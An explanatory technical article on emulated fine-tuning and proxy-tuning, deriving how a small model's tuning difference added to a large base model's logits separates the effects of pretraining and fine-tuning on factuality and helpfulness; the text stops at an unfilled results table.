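# Adding the difference between tuned and untuned language models, and where factuality comes from

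## Knowledge, truthfulness and the two stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it in two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of general text. In fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of chosen examples or human judgements, after which it can answer questions and follow instructions. Emulated fine-tuning (2023) and proxy-tuning (2024) are nearly the same method for making a large model behave as if it had been fine-tuned. Developers fine-tune a small model, calculate how that changed its score for every possible next token, and add the change to the large model's scores.

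The technique saves computing power, and it also helps researchers investigate the older question of which stage of training is responsible when a fine-tuned model gives a true answer. This is hard to determine from an ordinary model, because both stages were applied to the same network at the same size. Combining the pretraining of a large model with the fine-tuning of a small one separates the effects of the two stages, at least in principle. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) does this and reports that factuality improves mostly with the scale of pretraining and helpfulness mostly with the scale of fine-tuning. How much this result tells us depends on what "factuality" means, and researchers have used the word for at least three different measurements.

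### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining yields a base model, also called an untuned model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an approximation to the distribution of text in its corpus. The corpus does not label statements as true or false, so the model learns only what people tend to write. It also learns to continue text plausibly, which may not answer a question. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Their large base model tends to produce correct facts but strays from the question, and may give his year of birth. A small fine-tuned model reliably names a place, though it may be the wrong one.

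Fine-tuning closes the first of these gaps in several ways. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce good responses to sample prompts. In preference training, people judge which of several responses is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, laid out a sequence that many developers then followed: supervised fine-tuning, then training a separate reward model to predict human preferences, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. Human labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and "7B" means seven billion of them.) A tuned model, meaning a base model after any of this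 training, can be much more useful than a far larger base model even though it stores much less knowledge.

The two-stage picture was always a simplification, and it has become less accurate. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes a phase in between, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, in which developers mix general text with code, mathematics and often instruction-formatted data. The open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts before supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. If a base model has already been trained on thousands of formatted instructions, subtracting it from its tuned version removes part of what fine-tuning used to teach. Some developers release a checkpoint after each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses three open base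 models with such checkpoints, from the OLMo and Apertus families.

### From scores to a chosen token

At each step the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. For any two tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities (the log-odds) is one logit minus the other.

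There remains the choice of a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, usually after cutting off the unlikely tail: top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens up to a fixed share of the total probability. Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A low temperature sharpens the distribution, a high one flattens it, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. Suppose, with invented logits, that a model has to complete "The capital of Australia is":

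| Next token | Logit | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2 | 67% | 87% | 51% |
| Canberra | 1 | 24% | 12% | 31% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 9% | 2% | 19% |

Under greedy decoding this model is wrong every time, although it gives the right answer a probability of about a quarter. Changing the temperature won't fix this, because temperature never changes the order of the candidates. If fine-tuning raises the logit of "Canberra" by 2, the probability of that answer rises to about 71%, and the greedy answer becomes correct. The output would look the same whether fine-tuning taught the model the capital or brought out something pretraining had already put there. Much of the dispute about where factuality comes from is over cases like this one.

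### The view in 2023

In May 2023 two papers gave what became the standard answer to the dispute. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (the paper's word for the second stage) teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a little fine-tuning should achieve a lot. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65B base model from Meta's LLaMA family on 1,000 prompts and responses, 750 from community forums and other existing sources and 250 written by hand, with no preference training. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged the resulting model's responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer it to a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52 times as many examples.

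This striking result about fine-tuning data is only indirect evidence about knowledge, because the workers were choosing the response they thought better, not looking up facts. The size of the training set is stronger evidence. The 1,000 examples totaled about 750,000 tokens, which can cover only a small fraction of what people ask about, so whatever the model got right on other subjects must have come from pretraining. But this doesn't rule out that a larger set could add facts, or that a small one could change how often a model produces claims it has no basis for.

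Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did check facts in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned open models of 1.5B to 13B parameters on ChatGPT's responses, which many people then thought was a cheap way to match it. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The models had also picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model with the most training did too 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base model. But broad imitation reduced accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine.

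| Model | Fine-tuning data | Natural Questions score |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | none | 17 |
| 7B | broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 |
| 7B | ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 |
| 13B | none | 20 |
| 13B | broad ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
| 13B | ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 27 |
| ChatGPT | | 31 |

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities and that fine-tuning acts as a light "knowledge extractor". But in their table, fine-tuning on some 6,000 targeted examples lifted the 7B model from 17 to 22, past the untuned 13B model at 20, so on this test the right fine-tuning raised the score more than nearly doubling the model's size. This can still fit their hypothesis, because the test counts only answers that match a reference exactly, and the targeted examples extracted what the model knew by teaching it to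 reply in a few words. The losses can fit it too. The researchers attributed them to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks, and a chatty reply can contain the right name and still score zero. However, the score moved by up to 12 points at one model size for reasons that may have had little to do with what the model had stored, which is a concern for anyone using such scores to measure knowledge.

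This was the view in 2023, and its terms were loosely defined. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that nobody had precisely defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Supporters offered different kinds of evidence (that a few examples suffice, that changing a few parameters suffices, that a good prompt suffices), while critics used the same undefined words to attack the hypothesis.

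### Three measurements called factuality

Recall, the narrowest of the three, is giving the correct answer to a factual question from what the model has stored. Natural Questions measures recall, within the limits of exact matching. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, also measures it. As *Introducing SimpleQA* explains, a grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the share marked correct is the recall score.

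Long answers need another measure, because a biography can be right about the birthplace and wrong about the prizes. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits each text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58% and the earlier InstructGPT's scored 42%. Because the score measures precision, cutting a biography from 30 claims, 18 of them true, to 10 claims, 9 of them true, raises it from 60% to 90%, even though the reader gets half as many true facts. The score also excludes refusals. ChatGPT declined about 14% of the requests and InstructGPT almost none, which Min and colleagues presume helped ChatGPT's score.

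*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. A model can do this by answering correctly, rejecting a false premise, or abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know. A model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful, so the paper scores informativeness separately. The questions were written to draw out popular misconceptions, and larger models were generally less truthful on them. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model tested replied that you smash a mirror. The largest replied that you would have seven years of bad luck, because it had learned more of what people write, including superstitions. Lin and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning held more promise for truthfulness than scaling up alone, which is nearly the opposite of what the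 2023 papers concluded about knowledge. The two conclusions are compatible because truthfulness and knowledge are different quantities.

Two OpenAI models show that truthfulness can rise sharply while recall falls slightly. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), o4-mini answered 24% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. If abstentions count as truthful, as they do for Lin and colleagues, truthfulness rose from 25% to 74%.

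Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect this split. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't properly learned. By their rough lower bound, if a fifth of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear only once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could replace many of those errors with "I don't know" without teaching the model any new facts. They argue that it often doesn't because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an abstention, so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure. On this account, pretraining limits which facts a model can recall, and fine-tuning strongly influences whether it guesses or abstains on the rest.

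### Earlier methods that add and subtract models

Adding and subtracting the outputs of language models did not begin as a way to study knowledge. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to keep a model from producing toxic text. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on inoffensive comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert), and at every step changed the logits $z$ of an unmodified GPT-2 before the softmax:

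$$z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

The expert supplies $z^{+}$, the anti-expert supplies $z^{-}$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. If both give a token the same score, the steered model's score for that token doesn't change. Over 25 continuations of each harmless prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 13%. It fell to 12% when the expert and anti-expert were the small version of GPT-2 and the steered model was still the large one. The useful finding for later methods was that small models can steer a larger one through its outputs alone.

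*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) compares a large base model with a small one, without fine-tuning either. It searches for text that maximises the log-probability under the large model minus the log-probability under the small one, on the assumption that small models show the faults of large ones, such as repetition, more strongly. In the paper's opening example, the large model tends to repeat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" and gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. The small model gives "1961" even less, so the subtraction raises its rank. But subtraction alone also rewards nonsense. The highest score in the example went to "NetMessage", which had almost no probability under the large model and even less under the small one. The method therefore allows only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's most likely token,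 which leaves "1961" at the top. Human judges found the resulting text more coherent than text from ordinary sampling. The "1961" example suggests that the method might also improve factual accuracy, but the experiments measured qualities such as coherence, fluency and diversity and did not test accuracy.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced proxy-tuning, which uses the DExperts equation with different models. The expert is a small tuned model and the anti-expert is the same model before tuning, so the bracket holds the tuning difference, which is everything that fine-tuning did to the logits at that size. Mitchell and colleagues had already arrived at the proxy-tuning sum from the theory of reinforcement learning. Contrastive decoding instead uses a scale difference, a large base model minus a small one. Liu, Han and colleagues reported that proxy-tuning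 sometimes beat direct fine-tuning of the large model on knowledge-intensive tasks. They were referring to TruthfulQA, where a model can score higher by asserting less.

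## The formula, where it comes from and what it assumes

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning both come down to one line of arithmetic on logits. Write $B$ for the logits of a large base model and $b$ for those of a small one, with $T$ and $t$ for the logits of their tuned versions, so that capital letters always mean the large size. In place of $T$, which may not exist because nobody has tuned the large model, the method uses

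$$B + (t - b)$$

The derivation by Mitchell and colleagues lets us tell when this sum equals the result of actually tuning the large model.

### Fine-tuning as reward with a penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback raises the average reward of a model's responses while charging a penalty for moving away from a reference model. For a prompt $x$ and possible responses $y$, it looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

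$$\sum_y p(y|x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y p(y|x)\log\frac{p(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $p_0$ is the reference model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $p$ and $p_0$ are identical and grows as they become more different. $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response.

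This problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $p_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove it, take the logarithm of the solution, which gives $r/\beta = \log p^* - \log p_0 + \log Z$, and substitute this for the reward in the objective. The $p_0$ terms cancel, leaving

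$$\beta\log Z(x)\;-\;\beta\sum_y p(y|x)\log\frac{p(y|x)}{p^*(y|x)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The second is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $p$ to $p^*$, which reaches its minimum of zero only when $p = p^*$. The result is older than language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for the whole sequence of steps an AI agent takes.

The ideal tuned model is the reference model reweighted by reward. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and one response has a reward 1 higher than another, tuning multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^2$, about 7.4. A response that the reference model almost never gives stays rare unless its reward is very high.

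### The reward that a tuned model implies

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran this relation backwards. Given the two distributions, solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same amount to every response to that prompt. It therefore doesn't change which response people would prefer or which tuned model is optimal. Rafailov and colleagues used this fact to train models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without building a separate reward model, since the network being trained already defines one.

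Mitchell and colleagues apply the same step to any tuned model, however its developers trained it. They take the base model as the reference and define the reward as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of tuned to base probability. Substituting this reward into the solution gives exactly the tuned model, with $Z(x)=1$ and $\beta$ canceling out. This holds even for a model tuned on demonstrations alone, without any reward. It also holds for a model tuned in several stages, because the log ratios of successive stages add up to the log ratio of the last model to the first.

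Every possible tuned model is optimal for the reward read off from it, so the statement can't be false, and we can't learn from it what fine-tuning did. It is a change of notation that splits a tuned model into a base part and a remainder. The remainder can still be informative. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses it to find out what a model learned in fine-tuning. The method computes the logit difference between the tuned and base models over many contexts and ranks tokens by how often they appear among the largest changes.

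*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives a second interpretation of the same equation. The base model acts as a prior over text, the exponentiated reward as evidence, and the tuned model as the posterior. Under this interpretation, emulated fine-tuning takes the evidence that turned a small model's prior into its posterior and applies it to a large model's prior.

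### Swapping in a larger base model

The derivation has had no empirical content so far. It gets some when the base model and the log ratio come from different sizes:

$$p_{\text{up}}(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_B(y|x)\,\frac{p_t(y|x)}{p_b(y|x)}$$

This is up-scaling, which combines a large base model with a small model's tuning. The result is the distribution the large base model would reach if it were trained to the optimum on the reward implied by the small tuned model, with the penalty measured from the large base model. With the sizes swapped, the same formula gives down-scaling, which combines a small base model with a large model's tuning.

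Nobody can sample from this distribution directly. $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{450}$ responses of 100 tokens. Mitchell and colleagues therefore apply the formula to one token at a time. For a candidate token $v$ after the text so far, $c$, they use

$$p_{\text{up}}(v|c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_B(v|c)\,\frac{p_t(v|c)}{p_b(v|c)}$$

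where $Z(c)$ is a sum over the vocabulary only. The sampler runs all three networks on the same text, combines their probabilities, draws a token, appends it and starts again.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of three log-probabilities. A model's log-probability for a token is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, and such constants don't change the softmax. The formula is therefore the softmax of $B+t-b$, which is the equation Liu and colleagues use for proxy-tuning. The two methods differ in purpose and experiments but produce the same probabilities from the same three models.

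### What happens to the odds between two answers

For questions of fact, the useful consequence concerns any two candidate tokens, $u$ and $v$. Divide the formula for one by the formula for the other. The normalising constant $Z(c)$ cancels, and the logarithm of what remains is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{up}}(u)}{p_{\text{up}}(v)}=\log\frac{p_B(u)}{p_B(v)}+\left[\log\frac{p_t(u)}{p_t(v)}-\log\frac{p_b(u)}{p_b(v)}\right]$$

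The combined model's log-odds equal the large base model's log-odds plus the change that tuning made to the small model's log-odds. The small model's original log-odds are subtracted out.

Mitchell and colleagues' example about the birthplace of Yo-Yo Ma shows how this works. He was born in Paris in 1955. With invented numbers, suppose the three models complete the answer as follows:

| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Product | Up-scaled |
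|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.048 | 0.06 |
| Paris | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.614 | 0.75 |
| Boston | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.154 | 0.19 |

The product column is the large base probability times the small tuned probability, divided by the small base probability. Dividing each entry by the column's total gives the last column. The large base model most often gives the year, but it favours Paris over Boston by 4 to 1. The small tuned model usually names a city, but it gives both cities the same probability. Tuning cut the small model's probability for "1955" to less than a tenth of its earlier value and nearly doubled the probability of each city. Applying those factors to the large model makes the year unlikely and keeps the odds at 4 to 1 for Paris.

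Even a small model that gave the wrong answer a much higher probability would not make the result worse here. Suppose the small base model gives Paris a probability of 0.10 and Boston 0.40, and tuning again nearly doubles both, to 0.192 and 0.768. In the small model, Boston is 4 times as likely as Paris both before and after tuning, and the up-scaled probabilities are exactly the same as in the table.

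A small model does harm when tuning *changes* its odds in the wrong direction. For example, tuning might move the small base model that was evenly split between the cities to 0.04 for "1955", 0.24 for Paris and 0.72 for Boston. Its odds of Paris to Boston would go from 1:1 to 1:3, which would lower the large model's odds from 4:1 to 4:3. Greedy decoding would still pick Paris, but ordinary sampling would produce Boston about 39% of the time. If tuning had moved the small model's odds toward Boston by more than a factor of four, the up-scaled model would have ranked Boston above Paris, even though the large base model ranked them correctly.

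If tuning mostly changes the form of an answer and multiplies the probabilities of all the candidate answers by about the same factor, then by the identity an up-scaled model must rank those answers as the large base model does. The better factuality that Mitchell and colleagues found would then follow from the arithmetic. Only measurement can settle whether tuning leaves the odds between those answers unchanged.

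### The same sum as a corrected small model

Addition can be grouped in any order, so the three logits can also form

$$t + (B - b)$$

a small tuned model plus the scale difference. In this grouping a small chat model writes the text, and whatever pretraining at a larger size changed corrects it at each token. Liu and colleagues point out the resemblance to contrastive decoding, which has no tuned model to apply the difference to.

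Written this way, the formula has the same weakness that put "NetMessage" on top in contrastive decoding. It multiplies the small tuned model's probabilities by the ratio of large to small base probability, which can become very large for tokens with almost no probability under the small base model. If the small base model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the large base model gives it one in a thousand, the factor is 1,000. A token with probability 0.0005 under the small tuned model then scores the same as one with probability 0.5 and a factor of 1. Any network estimates the probabilities of such rare tokens poorly, so the factor may be mostly noise.

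Mitchell and colleagues tried a remedy for exploding ratios on Meta's Llama 2 models. They kept the factor only for the small tuned model's most probable tokens, up to a fixed share of the total probability, and set it to 1 for the rest. GPT-4, used as a fact-checker, counted 0.289 factual errors per prompt with a share of 95%, compared with 0.300 without the remedy. The count rose to about 0.35 with shares of 90% and 80%. They describe the gains as modest, and because errors fell at 95% but rose at 90%, there is little reason to think that exploding ratios caused many of them.

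### Turning the tuning up or down

Liu and colleagues also consider the version with a strength parameter from DExperts:

$$B+\alpha\,(t-b)$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the large base model, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary formula. In terms of the derivation, multiplying the tuning difference by $\alpha$ is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ imitates training with a weaker penalty. The change in the odds between two tokens is raised to the power $\alpha$. For the less fortunate small model above, whose tuning shifted it toward Boston, the results are:

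| $\alpha$ | 1955 | Paris | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 51% | 22% |
| 1 | 8% | 52% | 39% |
| 2 | under 1% | 31% | 69% |

Some tuning is necessary to get a city at all, but too much lets the small model's mistaken shift override what the large model had learned. The derivation gives $\alpha=1$, and Mitchell and colleagues count not having an extra setting to choose as an advantage of their method. But $\alpha=1$ is right only if the small model's reward is right for the large model. In Liu and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, the best $\alpha$ depended on whether one wanted truthful or informative answers.

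Because rewards add, we can mix two of them. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one small model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then weighted their log ratios by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. This lets a user choose the balance when generating text instead of during training.

### How the gap between two tuned models divides

The up-scaled logits are $B+(t-b)$ and the down-scaled logits are $b+(T-B)$. Add them together and both base models cancel:

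$$\text{up-scaled}+\text{down-scaled}=T+t$$

Subtracting $2t$ from both sides gives an exact division of the gap between the large and the small tuned model:

$$T-t=\underbrace{(B-b)}_{\text{up-scaled}\,-\,t}+\underbrace{\big[(T-B)-(t-b)\big]}_{\text{down-scaled}\,-\,t}$$

One part is the scale difference, which is what up-scaling adds to the small tuned model. The other is how much the tuning difference changes with size, which is all that down-scaling adds to the small tuned model.

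If the tuning difference did not depend on model size, the bracket would be zero. Up-scaling would then reproduce the large tuned model perfectly, and down-scaling would reproduce the small tuned model, with no improvement in helpfulness or anything else. Mitchell and colleagues found that scaling up fine-tuning alone improves helpfulness, so the tuning difference in their models must depend on size. The better up-scaling works as a substitute for tuning a large model, the less the scale of fine-tuning can explain.

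The division is exact for logits after the same text, but scores for behaviour need not divide the same way, because choosing a token involves thresholds. Under greedy decoding, for example, the correct answer to a question wins if its log-odds are positive. If the small tuned model's log-odds are −3 and each part of the gap adds 2, the large tuned model reaches +1 and is right, while the up-scaled and down-scaled models both reach −1 and are wrong. Neither part alone produces any of the improvement. If the small tuned model starts at −1 instead, each part alone produces all of it. In a long answer, the models also stop completing the same text once they choose different tokens. Percentages of improvement assigned to pretraining and fine-tuning can therefore add up to much less or much more than 100%.

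### Does tuning make the same change at every size?

For up-scaling whole responses to be exact, developers would have to train both sizes to the optimum on the same reward with the same $\beta$, measuring each model's penalty from its own base. Each tuned model would then equal its base times the same exponentiated reward, apart from normalisation.

Real training differs from this in several ways. *Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov and colleagues, describes a standard procedure in which the penalty is usually measured against a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, not against the base model, and people compare responses written by that same model. Small and large models therefore tend to get different training data even when their developers follow the same procedure.

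Supervised fine-tuning fits the ideal case worst. It trains a model to imitate a fixed set of responses, so two models of different sizes that both succeeded completely would end with the same probabilities, but would have needed different changes to reach them. Suppose the demonstrations imply odds of 4:1 for Paris over Boston. The large base model already has those odds, so tuning changes nothing. The small base model starts at 1:1, so tuning multiplies its odds by four. Up-scaling applies that factor to the large model's 4:1 and gets 16:1, which counts the same fact twice. Here the error favours the right answer, but if the demonstrations had contained a mistake, it would have left the up-scaled model somewhere between the mistake and the truth.

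*RAST* (2025) measured how similar the changes are across model sizes, in models that reinforcement learning had trained to reason. The researchers ran the same texts through tuned and base models of several sizes, computed the tuning difference at every token, and compared these differences between sizes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The more similar the differences were, the more of the benefit carried over from one size to another, as the theory predicts. But cosine similarity ignores magnitude, so two models can score 1 even when tuning changed one twice as much as the other, and $\alpha=1$ would then be the wrong strength.

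Mitchell and colleagues make the related assumption that the base model's log-probabilities represent the knowledge from pretraining, and that the tuning difference, or log ratio, represents the abilities from fine-tuning. As bookkeeping this is correct by definition, but the mathematics doesn't prevent the log ratio from containing facts. Liu and colleagues deliberately put facts there by training a 7B model further on news articles. They then added the resulting difference to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about later news rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, a small gain that came from information supplied by the 7B model.

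### Choosing one token at a time

Even if the reward is the same for every model size, the version of the formula that people actually run is not exact. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows what the log ratio of tuned to base probability equals for a single token in an optimally tuned model. Up to the factor $\beta$, it is the reward for that token plus the change in value from the text before the token to the text after it. Value is the expected future reward if the model continues from that point. For some openings, this value can be lower for a small model than for a large one, because the small model will make more mistakes later. The small model's tuning difference includes these lower values, and up-scaling passes them to the large model.

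Abstention is where this matters most for factuality. Suppose a model begins either with an answer or with "I'm not sure", and each base model does so half of the time. When it answers, the small base model is right 10% of the time and the large one 70%. Let the reward double the weight of correct answers, cut the weight of wrong ones to a third and leave abstentions alone. With these invented numbers the outcomes are:

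| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Small tuned | 13% | 20% | 67% |
| Large base | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Large, tuned directly | 56% | 4% | 40% |
| Large, up-scaled token by token | 31% | 2% | 67% |

Tuning makes the small model abstain more, which makes sense because it is usually wrong. Direct tuning makes the large model abstain less. The up-scaled model abstains at the small model's rate, because it chooses whether to abstain at the first token, before the large model's better knowledge has any effect. It asserts a falsehood slightly less often than the directly tuned model and gives the correct answer little more than half as often. It would therefore score better on a test of truthfulness but much worse on a test of recall.

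Applying the formula to whole responses would avoid this and give the same result as direct tuning. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a sampler that approximates such whole-text distributions for combined models. It generates many partial texts at once, gives each a weight, and at every step copies the promising ones and drops others. In the example, texts that began with an answer would get three times the weight of the abstentions once the name appeared, which would restore the correct balance of 60 to 40. The drawback is that the sampler has to generate many texts to produce one.

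### Shared vocabularies and access to scores

Adding logits makes sense only if the same position in each list stands for the same token. Liu and colleagues note that the small models can come from a different family than the large model, as long as the vocabularies match. If the vocabularies differ, a developer has to translate between them first. The Monte Carlo sampler, for example, can convert each model's token probabilities into probabilities for single bytes.

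The method also needs the large model's scores for its entire vocabulary, though not its parameters. Companies that sell access to a model often reveal less. For GPT-3.5, Liu and colleagues could get log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, and the service did not let them continue a partly written response. They were therefore limited to one-token answers, so their news test used multiple-choice questions and adjusted only the scores for the letters A to D.

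### Training the reward directly

In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) train the reward directly instead of deriving it from two language models. A separate network produces one reward value for each token in the vocabulary. Training adds these values to the log-probabilities of a frozen base model, applies the softmax, and adjusts only the reward network, using the same examples and loss as ordinary fine-tuning. A user can then add the trained reward to any base model with the same vocabulary, which requires running two networks for each token instead of three.

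The change does not limit what a tuned model can express. Every tuned model corresponds to exactly one reward if the average of $e^{r}$ under the base model is fixed at 1. (The paper omits the exponential from this condition, but the log ratio satisfies the condition only with it.) In tests of mathematics and instruction-following with Llama, Qwen and Falcon models, the trained reward did about as well as emulated fine-tuning.

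Chijiwa and colleagues also prove a bound showing that similar base models give similar tuned models. If the KL divergence between the old and new base models is at most $\varepsilon$, and no token's exponentiated reward exceeds the average by more than a constant factor, then the divergence between the two resulting tuned models is at most of the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The bound is weak for up-scaling, where people use the larger base model because it differs from the smaller one. It also compares the new combination only with the old one, not with a large model that someone has actually fine-tuned.

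Their experiments on writing code include a case where the transfer failed. With rewards trained on a 1B-parameter Falcon 3 model, the 7B and 10B models scored lower than they had with no tuning. The researchers say this happened because the 1B model had hardly improved at code during training, so its reward contained no useful information about code and acted as noise on the larger models.

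## How emulated fine-tuning scaled each stage separately

A large chat model usually makes fewer factual errors than a small one from the same family, and people usually find it more helpful. To find out how much each stage of training contributes to these gains, Mitchell and colleagues used their formula to build the two combinations that developers don't release:

| | Small model's tuning difference | Large model's tuning difference |
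|---|---|---|
| Small base model | small tuned model | down-scaled |
| Large base model | up-scaled | large tuned model |

Scale here means the number of parameters, so scaling up fine-tuning means taking the tuning difference from a larger network, not training on more examples. The researchers published the experiment in October 2023 and presented an extended version with the same main result in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

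### Models, prompts and sampling

The comparison covered three families of open models, all of them now several generations old.

| Family | Base models | Tuned models | Type of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 7B and 65B | Vicuna, 7B and 33B | supervised, on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared |
| Llama 2 | 7B and 70B | Llama 2 chat, 7B and 70B | supervised, then reinforcement learning from human feedback |
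| Falcon | 7B and 180B | Falcon instruct/chat, 7B and 180B | supervised, on shared chatbot conversations |

In the Llama 1 family, the large tuned model has only about half as many parameters as the 65B base model, because nobody had released a Vicuna model of that size.

Each system answered 256 prompts from each of two collections. Anthropic-HH contains conversations between people and a chatbot, made for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. Its prompts are mostly everyday requests, such as for film recommendations or help with home maintenance. Mitchell and colleagues sampled from the whole set, including the harmlessness part, but kept only single-turn conversations so that GPT-4 would not grade earlier replies written by another model. ELI5 ("explain like I'm five") comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of science, history and everyday life. They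 kept only questions of up to 30 words. The ELI5 questions are harder and more directly about facts, so they test factuality better.

All systems drew their tokens at temperature 1.0 from the full distribution, without top-k or nucleus sampling.

### What GPT-4 had to judge

GPT-4 graded each response twice. For factuality, it had to count the factual inaccuracies. The prompt included a warning that eloquent responses may still contain many inaccuracies, and an instruction to give no score to unethical or illegal responses. For helpfulness, GPT-4 had to estimate the probability, from 0 to 100, that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied. This prompt included a reminder that longer responses aren't necessarily better. In both cases, GPT-4 had to write out its reasoning before giving a number.

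The helpfulness prompt included the user's question, but the factuality prompt contained only the response. A chatbot would therefore have made no error if it gave Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth to someone who had asked for his birthplace, or if it declined to answer. This makes the error count closer to a measure of truthfulness than of recall. Unlike the TruthfulQA score, it is three times as high for three false statements as for one.

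Mitchell and colleagues then put both measures on a common scale, where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1. If $s$ is a system's average, its normalised score is

$$\frac{s-s_{\text{small tuned}}}{s_{\text{large tuned}}-s_{\text{small tuned}}}$$

This also works for errors, where lower is better, because both differences change sign. For example, if the small tuned model averages 0.8 errors per response and the large one 0.5, a system that averages 0.6 has closed two thirds of the gap and scores 0.67. A negative score means the system did worse than the small tuned model.

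### The results by family

Averaged over the three families and both sets of prompts, up-scaling scored 0.67 on factuality and 0.30 on helpfulness. Down-scaling scored 0.31 on factuality and 0.73 on helpfulness. These averages are the basis for the claim that scaling up pretraining mostly improves factuality and scaling up fine-tuning mostly improves helpfulness. The separate results are less uniform:

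| Prompts and family | Factuality, up-scaled | Factuality, down-scaled | Helpfulness, up-scaled | Helpfulness, down-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
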